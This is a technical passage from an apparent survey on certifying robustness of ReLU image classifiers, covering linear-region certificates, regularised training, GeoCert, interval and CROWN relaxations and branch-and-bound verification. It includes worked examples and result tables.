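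Randomized smoothing offers indirect evidence that curvature helps. Averaging over noise rounds off the level lines of a piecewise linear network, and Leino suggests that this may be one reason for smoothing's higher certified accuracies. But smoothing differs from Lipschitz certification in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

LipNeXt is not entirely piecewise linear either. Before the final classification, it summarises each channel by the square root of the sum of its squared values over all image positions. This function is curved and, for two positive values, equals $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, the rounded score needed at Leino's corner. Hu and colleagues chose this pooling to keep the network 1-Lipschitz and do not present it as an answer to Leino. Their ablations vary the optimiser, shifts, padding and activation but not the pooling, so the contribution of this one curved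 layer is unknown.

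## The linear region around an input and what it guarantees

A Lipschitz certificate needs a bound on the margin's slope near the input. In a ReLU network, almost every input lies inside a linear region, a set of inputs on which every hidden unit stays on or stays off. The network is an affine function there (a matrix times the input plus a constant vector), so the slope is constant and needs no bounding. The exact formula for linear classifiers therefore holds until a perturbation leaves the region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, used this to develop a certificate and a training method that makes the regions larger.

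### One pass gives the polytope and the affine map

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W^{(l)}$ and offsets $b^{(l)}$. Write $h^{(l)}(x)$ for the numbers that enter the ReLU units of layer $l$, and σ for the ReLU function applied to each entry:

$$h^{(1)}(x) = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}, \qquad h^{(l)}(x) = W^{(l)}\,\sigma\big(h^{(l-1)}(x)\big) + b^{(l)}.$$

The last vector, $h^{(L+1)}(x)$, holds the class scores. The only nonlinear step is σ, and at a fixed input it multiplies each positive entry by 1 and each negative entry by 0. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros. Replacing σ by $\Sigma^{(l)}$ turns the whole network into a chain of affine maps, which collapses into one map per layer:

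$$V^{(1)} = W^{(1)},\quad a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}, \qquad V^{(l)} = W^{(l)}\Sigma^{(l-1)}V^{(l-1)}, \quad a^{(l)} = W^{(l)}\Sigma^{(l-1)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}.$$

The forward pass determines which units are on, so it can also build these matrices layer by layer. To do this, it carries a matrix with one column per input feature along with the usual activation vector.

The collapsed maps remain valid at another input $z$ if $z$ produces the same pattern of on and off units. Suppose every layer before layer $l$ has kept its pattern. Then the number entering unit $i$ of layer $l$ is $V_i^{(l)}\cdot z + a_i^{(l)}$, and the unit keeps its state as long as this number keeps its sign. That is one linear inequality, satisfied on one side of a hyperplane. Imposing the inequality for every hidden unit gives

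$$Q(x) = \big\{ z : s_i^{(l)}\big(V_i^{(l)}\cdot z + a_i^{(l)}\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all hidden units} \big\},$$

where $s_i^{(l)}$ is the sign at $x$. A set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, and $Q(x)$ has one inequality per hidden unit. The word "almost" in the claim about inputs excludes those at which some unit receives exactly zero. They lie on flat pieces without volume. Convolutions, skip connections and max-pooling fit the same description, with additional inequalities where a pooling layer picks the largest of several values.

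### Two distances and the theorem

The distance from $x$ to a hyperplane $w\cdot z + b = 0$ in the $p$-norm is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_q$, by the dual-norm argument that gave the linear classifier its formula. Applied to the hyperplanes of the hidden units, it gives the distance from $x$ to the edge of its linear region:

$$d_B(x) = \min_{l,\,i}\ \frac{\big|V_i^{(l)}\cdot x + a_i^{(l)}\big|}{\big\|V_i^{(l)}\big\|_q}.$$

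Some of these hyperplanes may not touch the polytope, because others lie in between. The hyperplane nearest to $x$ always touches it, because any other hyperplane that crossed the straight path from $x$ to the closest point of the nearest one would be nearer. The distance from $x$ to the polytope's boundary is therefore the distance to the nearest hyperplane.

Applied to the class scores, with $c$ the predicted class, the same formula gives the distance to the decision boundary that the affine map would have if it held everywhere:

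$$d_D(x) = \min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q}.$$

Croce and colleagues prove that $d_D(x)$ is exactly the minimal perturbation if $d_D(x) \le d_B(x)$, and that $d_B(x)$ is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation if $d_B(x) \le d_D(x)$.

Any point closer to $x$ than both the edge of $Q(x)$ and the affine map's decision boundary lies inside $Q(x)$, so the network agrees with the affine map there. The affine map also still has a positive margin over every rival class at that point. The decision is therefore the same at every such point, and the smaller of the two distances is always a certificate. If the smaller one is $d_D$, the distance to the decision boundary, then the closest point on that boundary is no further from $x$ than the edge of the region. The network agrees with the affine map at that point too, so the network's own margin is zero there.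 A perturbation of size $d_D$ thus changes the decision, and no smaller one does.

If $d_B$ is the smaller distance, the second half of the argument fails because the closest point on the affine boundary may lie outside $Q(x)$, where the network follows a different affine map. The argument then gives no guarantee beyond $d_B$, however large the margin is.

Hein and Andriushchenko's local Lipschitz theorem gives the same certificate when the radius $R$ of its ball is $d_B$, the distance to the region's edge. The gradient difference is constant inside the region, so its largest norm over the ball is $\|V_c-V_s\|_q$, and the theorem caps the certified radius at $R$. The theorem does not allow kinks, but there are none inside this ball. A larger ball could give a larger certified radius, but only with a bound on the gradient differences in the other regions it reaches.

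When the altered input must be a valid image, the shortest path to a hyperplane may leave the permitted pixel range, so the distance within that range is longer. Croce and colleagues account for this by solving a small convex problem for each of the nearest hyperplanes, and they report that it raises the lower bounds by 20 per cent on average. The plain distance never exceeds the constrained one, so they go through the hyperplanes in order of plain distance and stop once the next plain distance exceeds the smallest constrained distance found so far. As a result, they need to solve only a few of these problems per input.

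### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network has two input features and the margin between its two classes is

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2).$$

The two units switch on or off along the lines $z_1 = -z_2$ and $z_1 = z_2$, which divide the plane into four linear regions. Where both units are on, $g(z) = 2z_2$, so the decision boundary there is the horizontal axis to the right of the origin. Where only the first unit is on, $g(z) = z_1+z_2$. The table shows the theorem applied at three inputs in the ℓ2 norm.

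| Input | Units on | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Guaranteed radius | True minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | both | 0.566 | 0.2 | 0.2 (exact) | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | both | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | first only | 0.354 | 1.061 | 0.354 | 1 |

At (1, 0.2) the margin is 0.4 and its slope is 2, so $d_D = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. The line $z_1=z_2$ is $0.8/\sqrt2 \approx 0.566$ away, so the ball of radius 0.2 stays inside the linear region and $d_D$ is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

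Moving the input up to (1, 0.5) brings it closer to the line $z_1=z_2$, at a distance of $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$, and farther from the decision boundary, at a distance of 0.5. The true minimal perturbation is also 0.5, straight down to (1, 0), so $d_D$ is correct here. The theorem does not guarantee this, because part of the ball of radius 0.5 lies across the line, where the decision might have changed at a smaller distance.

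For example, under the affine map of its region, the input (0.5, 1) is $1.5/\sqrt2 \approx 1.061$ from the decision boundary, towards the lower left. The real boundary is closer, at a distance of 1 at (0.5, 0), because the margin falls faster once the second unit switches on. $d_D$ is therefore not a valid certified radius for this input.

### Why the nearest boundary is close

Every hidden unit contributes a boundary, and $d_B$ is the distance to the nearest one. A network can therefore have thousands of units that are far from switching at an input and still get a tiny certificate because one unit is close to switching. Suppose a network has 1,024 hidden units, and the distances from the input to their hyperplanes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The average distance would be 5, but the nearest hyperplane would on average be about 0.01 away.

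In a deep network, a unit in the first layer splits the input space along a hyperplane. A unit in a later layer receives a piecewise linear function of the input, so its boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, and it can pass through the same neighbourhood more than once. In the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through input space grows only in proportion to the number of units.

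At the start of training, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary between linear regions is provably at least a constant divided by the number of units $N$. The inputs within distance ε of a boundary form a thin layer whose volume is roughly ε times the total boundary area, which grows in proportion to $N$. If ε is a small constant divided by $N$, a fixed share of the inputs lies outside this layer, at least ε from every boundary.

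Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, worked out the constant of proportionality for a network with one input feature, random Gaussian weights and wide layers. With a common choice of weight variances and a bias variance of 1, a unit in layer $l$ creates on average

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{2}{l}}$$

boundaries between −1 and 1. That is 0.61 for a unit in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.44 in the third. A network with three layers of 64 units should then have about 99 boundaries in this interval, one every 0.02 on average. The formula holds in the limit of wide layers and says nothing about trained weights.

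### Region sizes in trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick measured how these distances change during training. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and computed the distance to the nearest boundary for 10,000 random inputs, drawn to match the mean and variance of the training images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for three layers of 64 units. Real training or test images gave similar results.

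The distance rose quickly early in training and then fell more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network may first learn patterns that generalise, while regions grow, and later fit individual examples, while regions shrink. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same rise and fall around the data points of four datasets. Its method counts the units whose boundaries might reach a given ball. If there are $C$ such units, the ball meets at most $2^C$ regions, and if $C = 0$ the whole ball lies in one region.

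The average distance to the nearest region boundary does not certify any single input. In a network with four layers of 16 units, Hanin and Rolnick found that this distance varied by many orders of magnitude across inputs, both before and after training. They offer the typical distance as a heuristic lower bound on the usual distance to an adversarial example. This bound is very loose. Croce and colleagues had to change MNIST images by 0.98 on average to fool an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units, while the range $0.4/N$ to $1.5/N$ would give an average distance to the boundary of at most about 0.0015 for a network of that size.

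Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the density of boundaries between linear regions around the data by adding a little random noise to each unit's bias and averaging. A unit contributes a lot to this density when it is close to switching or when its input has a steep gradient, the same conditions that make its term in $d_B$ small. They prove that the density limits how much the network's output varies over the data. They also reproduced behaviour similar to that in earlier experiments by Humayun and colleagues, in which the number of regions near the data dropped sharply late in training while robustness to adversarial examples rose. A lower density makes a large $d_B$ more likely, but it doesn't give a radius for a particular image.

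Özkan and Hirsch counted how many units switch along straight segments between data points in a breast cancer dataset. Training reduced the count between points of the same class and increased it between points of different classes, compared with random initialisation. This helps certification because it leaves fewer boundaries inside each class. But the result comes from one small dataset, and a count along a segment does not measure the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, which may lie in another direction.

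Common training techniques can weaken the certificate. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's input using the mean and spread of the current batch of training examples. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that this positions every boundary relative to the centre of the batch. The unit's own bias no longer affects the boundary, which moves only with a learned shift, in proportion to how widely the batch is spread along the unit's weights. On synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they found that boundaries cut small ℓ∞ windows around the data more often with batch normalisation than without it. If a window is centred on an input, a single cut puts $d_B$ below the window's radius.

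*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds that batch normalisation and dropout both produce many more linear regions than plain training. Batch normalisation made the regions smaller, and dropout added regions mainly around the decision boundaries. The theorem gives an exact answer only if the region around a data point contains a piece of the decision boundary, and dropout made this less likely.

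### Training for larger regions

Croce and colleagues concluded that the certificate was nearly useless for ordinary networks and changed the training instead. Their maximum-margin regulariser adds a penalty for each training input that lies too close to either kind of boundary:

$$\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $\bar d_D$ is $d_D$ computed with the true label, so it is negative for a misclassified input and the penalty stays high. Each term vanishes once its distance exceeds the target, $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$. In their searches the best targets were equal and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius they wanted to certify. They penalise several of the nearest hyperplanes at once, because pushing only the nearest one at each step is slow. The number penalised starts at 10 per cent of the hidden units and goes down to 2 per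 cent.

The experiments used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, a network with the same number of units spread over ten layers, and a small convolutional network. The table shows the share of test points at which $d_D \le d_B$ in the ℓ2 norm. At these points, the theorem gives the exact minimal perturbation. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Network | Exact answers, ordinary training | Exact answers, regularised | Test error, ordinary | Test error, regularised |
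|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
| Traffic signs | 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.73% | 7.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% | 10.53% | 11.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% | 8.86% | 10.30% |
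| MNIST | 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| MNIST | 10 hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.81% | 1.87% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.97% | 1.17% |

The traffic sign result with one hidden layer is the most striking and the least typical. The answer can be exact only when the decision boundary is closer to the input than every region boundary, which is more likely when the decision boundary is near. On traffic signs, the regularised network's average minimal perturbation was 0.69. On MNIST, the attack needed a perturbation of 1.69 on average, while the theorem's guarantee averaged 0.22, so the regions would have had to be several times larger to reach the decision boundary.

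The convolutional networks were the most accurate, but they yielded almost no exact answers on any dataset. This may be because they have several thousand hidden units, while the others have 1,024, so the nearest boundary is likely to be closer to the input. Croce and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

When the theorem gives only a lower bound, that bound can also be weaker than one from a competing method. Croce and colleagues compared it with Wong and Kolter's relaxation method, which covers the whole ball rather than a single region. On the regularised traffic sign network with one hidden layer, both methods gave an average lower bound of 0.69. On MNIST, the relaxation averaged 0.69 and the theorem 0.22. Searching up to five neighbouring regions raised the theorem's average to 0.29.

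Larger regions helped other verifiers more than they helped the theorem. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, which encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, has to check both states of every unit that might switch within the ball. Croce and colleagues ran it on 1,000 MNIST test images with a convolutional network, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. For the ordinarily trained network, the run took almost 2,000 minutes, about the maximum the limit allowed, and left nearly every image unresolved. The time needed to resolve all the images is therefore unknown and could be far greater. For the regularised networks, the run took between 35 and 79 minutes and resolved at least 99.3 per cent of the images.

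Verification became faster and the bounds improved as the penalty's weight rose to 2, but at a weight of 3 the network was less robust and took longer to verify. The penalty also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the convolutional network trained for ℓ∞ robustness misclassified 34.6 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 24.6 per cent under ordinary training.

### Penalising only the decision distance

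A penalty on $\bar d_D$ alone would be simpler, and other researchers had already proposed a similar loss to enlarge margins. For comparison, Croce and colleagues trained networks with only this penalty, choosing models with similar test error. The table gives average ℓ2 distances on the first 1,000 test images, with lower bounds from Wong and Kolter's method and upper bounds from an attack.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Both distances: lower bound | Both distances: attack | Decision distance only: lower bound | Decision distance only: attack |
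|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |

Adding the region term raised the lower bound in all six cases, by factors ranging from 1.4 to more than 5. Its effect on the size of the change the attack needed was mixed. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the size was the same with and without the term. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, it fell from 1.30 for the network trained on the decision distance alone to 0.85 for the network trained with the region term as well.

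Enlarging the regions therefore made robustness much easier to prove without reliably making the network harder to attack. The attack gives only upper bounds on robustness, so the network that looks more robust on Fashion-MNIST may not be. This doubt does not apply to the fully regularised network with one hidden layer on traffic signs, because its lower and upper bounds coincide.

### Growing a ball through neighbouring regions

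The guarantee can extend beyond the region. If the nearest boundary is a region boundary, a program can cross it, compute the affine map on the other side and continue. Croce and colleagues do this for at most five neighbouring regions. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that continues until it reaches the decision boundary.

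GeoCert starts with the polytope around the input, keeping only the part where the decision is unchanged. It computes the distance from the input to each facet (flat side) of the polytope and stores the facets in a list sorted by distance. It then removes the nearest facet from the list. If that facet belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the minimal perturbation and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, GeoCert examines the polytope on the other side, adds the new facets to the list and repeats from the removal step. Crossing a facet normally changes the state of exactly one unit, so GeoCert finds the next polytope by flipping that unit's entry in the pattern of on and off units and recomputing the inequalities.

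In the two-unit network, GeoCert's list for the input (1, 0.5) starts with the line $z_1=z_2$, at distance 0.354, and the decision boundary, at distance 0.5. GeoCert removes the line and opens the region above it, where only the first unit is on. The other side of that region is 1.118 away, so the decision boundary is now the nearest facet on the list and the algorithm returns 0.5. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary, which a single region could not provide.

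GeoCert cannot skip a closer decision boundary, because it removes facets from its list in order of distance. When it opens a polytope, the straight line from the input to any point on a new facet must first leave the part already explored, through a facet that was on the list. That older facet is at least as close as the new one, and at least as far away as every facet already removed. So the distances of the removed facets never decrease, and the first decision facet GeoCert reaches is the nearest. A user can therefore stop the search at any time and keep the distance reached so far as a valid certificate.

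To make the search efficient, Jordan and colleagues also had to bound the number of flat pieces in the outer boundary of a group of linear regions. For an arbitrary union of polytopes, this number can grow exponentially with the dimension. In a ReLU network, any two linear regions that touch share a complete face, so the number is at most the total number of inequalities defining the regions.

This keeps the boundary manageable for a given number of regions, but it doesn't limit that number. When GeoCert orders facets by distance alone, it has to open every polytope that intersects the ball whose radius is the minimal perturbation, because any unopened one might contain a closer decision boundary. If the boundaries of 20 units cross the ball, it can contain up to $2^{20}$ regions, or about a million, and for 30 units the maximum is about a billion. Each region may also require solving one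 optimisation problem per hidden unit, which is a linear program in ℓ∞ and a quadratic program in ℓ2.

Jordan and colleagues reduce the work with a Lipschitz bound. In place of the distance, they sort the facets by the smallest value on each of

$$\|y-x\|_p + \min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j(y)}{L_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$ and $L_j$ is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The second term is the smallest distance that could still separate the point $y$ from a decision boundary. It is zero on the decision boundary itself, so the answer stays exact, and it delays the search in directions where the classifier has a large margin. At the input itself, the expression equals the Lipschitz certificate, so GeoCert starts from that radius and can only improve on it.

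The experiments compared the average distances and running times of GeoCert, a mixed-integer solver, and Fast-Lip, a Lipschitz certificate by Weng and colleagues. They used two very small networks and 128 MNIST validation images of ones and sevens.

| Hidden units | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact distance | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
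| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The mixed-integer solver was faster in every case. GeoCert took longer on the network with fewer units, which is consistent with its running time depending on how many regions the ball intersects and not directly on network size.

On a third network, with 60 hidden units, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image. Jordan and colleagues compared the bounds each method had reached by then, and GeoCert's were larger than the solver's on every image. On five randomly chosen images, GeoCert certified radii between 1.356 and 2.499, while the solver certified 1.0 or 2.0. The comparison favours GeoCert somewhat, because the solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report values between them. On one of the five images, GeoCert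 improved the Fast-Lip bound only from 1.319 to 1.356.

Sixty units were too many for a five-minute search, whereas the regularised traffic sign network, with 1,024 units, needed no search for 99.97 per cent of the test points. The two experiments used different data and training, but they illustrate that a network's size is a poor guide to the number of regions near its inputs.

### Later methods that depend on stable units

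A unit is stable within a ball if it stays on or stays off throughout, so its boundary misses the ball. If all units are stable, the ball lies in one linear region, and the theorem of Croce and colleagues determines whether the prediction can change within the ball. If some are unstable, a verifier has to handle the regions they create, and verifiers differ mainly in how they do this.

A mixed-integer solver needs a binary variable for each unstable unit but none for a stable one. Relaxation methods such as Wong and Kolter's treat stable units exactly and allow a larger set of values only for unstable ones, so all their looseness comes from the unstable units. GeoCert drops the facets of any unit it can prove stable, and also obtains a smaller Lipschitz bound. Croce and colleagues note that these verifiers work well only if most units keep their state under small changes of the input, which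 is why their regulariser helped verifiers that never compute $d_B$.

Xiao and colleagues trained directly for stability by adding a loss term that favours units keeping the same sign across the ball. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, their convolutional network had a certified error of 5.7 per cent. Croce and colleagues reached 3.6 per cent with the same architecture by combining their regulariser with adversarial training. The comparison is approximate, because one figure comes from the full test set and the other from its first 1,000 images.

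Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, such as LipNeXt, do not need stable units, because the same constant holds however many region boundaries cross the ball. Randomized smoothing does not need them either, because it uses only the network's outputs.

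## Computer proofs that cross many linear regions

GeoCert searches outward from the first linear region, visiting neighbouring regions one at a time, but a norm ball can contain too many regions to visit. Most verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, without listing regions. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the decision cannot change anywhere in the ball, however many regions it contains. If the bound is negative for any of them, the result is inconclusive, and a complete verifier divides the problem into smaller cases until it has an answer.

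The two-unit network from the previous section, with margin $g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$, is small enough to work through each method by hand. We measure perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm. At the input (1, 0.5) the units receive 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1. The second unit switches off at the line $z_1 = z_2$. A perturbation of size ε can change $z_1 - z_2$ by up to $2\varepsilon$, so this line is $0.5/2 = 0.25$ away, which is the radius the region theorem certifies. The minimal perturbation has size 0.5 and lowers $z_2$ to zero, where both units output the same number and the margin is zero.

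### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible values through each layer. If the inputs to a linear layer lie within $\rho$ of $\mu$, entry by entry, then its outputs lie within $|W|\rho$ of $W\mu + b$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

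In the example, the first unit receives a number between $1.5-2\varepsilon$ and $1.5+2\varepsilon$, and the second a number between $0.5-2\varepsilon$ and $0.5+2\varepsilon$. The lowest margin these ranges allow, for ε up to 0.75, is

$$(1.5-2\varepsilon) - (0.5+2\varepsilon) = 1-4\varepsilon,$$

which is positive for ε below 0.25. That this equals the region bound is a coincidence. The region theorem stops at 0.25 because the second unit might switch. Interval bounds stop there because they combine the lowest output of the first unit, which needs a small $z_1$, with the highest output of the second, which needs a large one. Inside the region the true margin is $2z_2$ and $z_1$ cancels, but the intervals have lost that information. At (1, 0.2) the region theorem gives the exact distance of 0.2, and intervals certify only 0.1.

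A different choice of weights can repair some of these losses but not all. For example, the margin $|t| - 1$ for a single input $t$ can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) - 1$. The points −2, 0 and 2 all lie at distance 1 from a decision boundary. Interval analysis certifies −2 and 2 up to that distance, but it certifies 0 only up to 0.5. Within ε of 0, each unit can reach ε, so the upper bound on the margin is $2\varepsilon - 1$, which is negative only when ε is below 0.5. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem does not measure how much is lost on images.

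### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that an unstable unit receives a number $v$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $y$ follows a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. The smallest convex set that contains this line is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

Replacing every unstable unit with its triangle turns the search for the lowest margin into a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle such programs well. The true network satisfies all the inequalities, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the margin.

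In the example, the second unit becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.25, with $l = 0.5-2\varepsilon$ and $u = 0.5+2\varepsilon$. Its output counts against the margin, so the worst case lies on the upper edge of the triangle. The slope of that edge is at most 1, so lowering either feature lowers the bound, and the minimum is at the corner $(1-\varepsilon,\ 0.5-\varepsilon)$. There the unit still receives 0.5, while the triangle allows an output of

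$$\frac{0.5+2\varepsilon}{4\varepsilon}\cdot 2\varepsilon = 0.25+\varepsilon.$$

The margin is therefore at least $(1.5-2\varepsilon) - (0.25+\varepsilon) = 1.25-3\varepsilon$, which is positive for ε below $5/12$, or about 0.417. At that radius, the triangle allows the unit to output 0.667 at the worst corner, where the real unit outputs 0.5. The bound is below 0.5 only because of this difference.

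### Backward linear bounds

Solving a linear program for every input is slow on large networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit with only one upper line and one lower line and needs no solver.

CROWN works from the output back to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a unit's weight is positive, the method replaces the unit by its lower line, and where the weight is negative, by its upper line. What remains is a linear function of the numbers entering that layer, and so of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the replacement layer by layer gives a single linear function of the input, $\Omega \cdot z + d$, that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball. Its minimum follows from the dual norm, as for a linear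 classifier:

$$\Omega\cdot x + d - \varepsilon\,\|\Omega\|_q .$$

Take ε = 0.4 in the example. The second unit receives a number between −0.3 and 1.3, so its upper line is $0.8125\,(v+0.3)$. Substituting that line gives

$$g(z) \ \ge\ z_1+z_2-0.8125\,(z_1-z_2+0.3) \ =\ 0.1875\,z_1+1.8125\,z_2-0.24375.$$

At (1, 0.5) the right-hand side is 0.85. The absolute values of its two coefficients sum to 2, so a perturbation of size 0.4 lowers it by at most 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.05, which certifies the input. The lower bound from intervals is −0.6 at the same radius. CROWN matches the triangle relaxation here because only the upper edge matters. When an unstable unit adds to the margin, CROWN has to use a single lower line in place of the triangle's two lower edges, so its bound can be looser.

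Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line for a ReLU. Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, while CROWN chooses the slope separately for each unit. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, a lower line of slope 1 is exact for every positive input. If it ranges from −3 to 1, a slope of 0 is exact for every negative input. Zhang and colleagues attribute certified bounds up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's to this flexibility. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid by enclosing them between lines.

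CROWN needs the range $[l, u]$ of every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and it gets each range from another backward pass that starts at that unit. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of about one minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a stepwise search for the highest bound. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

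### Splitting a unit into its two cases

Treating one unstable unit exactly can tighten a relaxation that fails to certify an input. In the example, if the second unit is on, the margin is $2z_2$, which is at least $1-2\varepsilon$ and therefore positive for ε below 0.5. If the unit is off, the margin is $z_1+z_2$, which is at least $1.5-2\varepsilon$ and therefore positive for ε below 0.75. These cases cover the whole ball, so the decision holds for every perturbation smaller than 0.5. The point (1, 0), at a distance of exactly 0.5, has a margin of zero, so the bound of 0.5 is exact.

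| Method | Lower bound on the margin, for ε between 0.25 and 0.5 | Value at ε = 0.4 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region theorem | none | none | 0.25 |
| Intervals | $1-4\varepsilon$ | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Triangle or CROWN | $1.25-3\varepsilon$ | 0.05 | 0.417 |
| One split | $1-2\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier starts with the original problem in a queue. It takes a problem from the queue and bounds the margin with a fast relaxation. If the bound is positive, that problem is finished. Otherwise a rule picks an unstable unit, and the verifier adds two new problems to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off. When the queue is empty, every case has a proof, so the input is certified. If the bound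 is still negative after every unit has a fixed state, nothing is left to relax, so the property is false.

Fixing a unit's state also restricts the inputs to one side of its boundary, and using that restriction can raise the lower bound further. When the second unit is off, $z_1 - z_2$ is at most zero. At ε = 0.4, ignoring this gives a lower bound of 0.7 in this branch. For any β ≥ 0, adding $\beta(z_1-z_2)$ to the margin never raises it in this branch, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. The minimum of the sum over the ball is $0.7+0.5\beta$ for β between 0 and 1, so β = 1 gives a bound of 1.2, which is the true minimum in this branch. β-CROWN includes such multipliers in its backward pass, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program for each branch. The β in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to this method.

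A verifier's running time depends largely on how many subproblems it has to bound. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On four of them, the bound never fell from one split to the next along at least 97 per cent of the paths. On the fifth, an MNIST network, the share was 72 per cent, though single steps that lowered the bound were still rare. Because the bound mostly rises, a verifier can split several units at once, check whether the bound has turned positive and, if so, search back for the first depth at which it did. On 500 verification problems, this shortened the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent compared with existing tools.

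The mixed-integer formulation, which Tjeng and colleagues' verifier uses, describes the same two cases with a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le v - l\,(1-a), \qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, then $y = v$, and if $a = 0$, then $y = 0$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle again. A general-purpose solver therefore starts from the triangle bound and branches on the variables $a$. The formulation is exact, but unlike backward bounds it does not exploit the network's layered structure, and α,β-CROWN uses it only on smaller networks.

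### Why run time can explode

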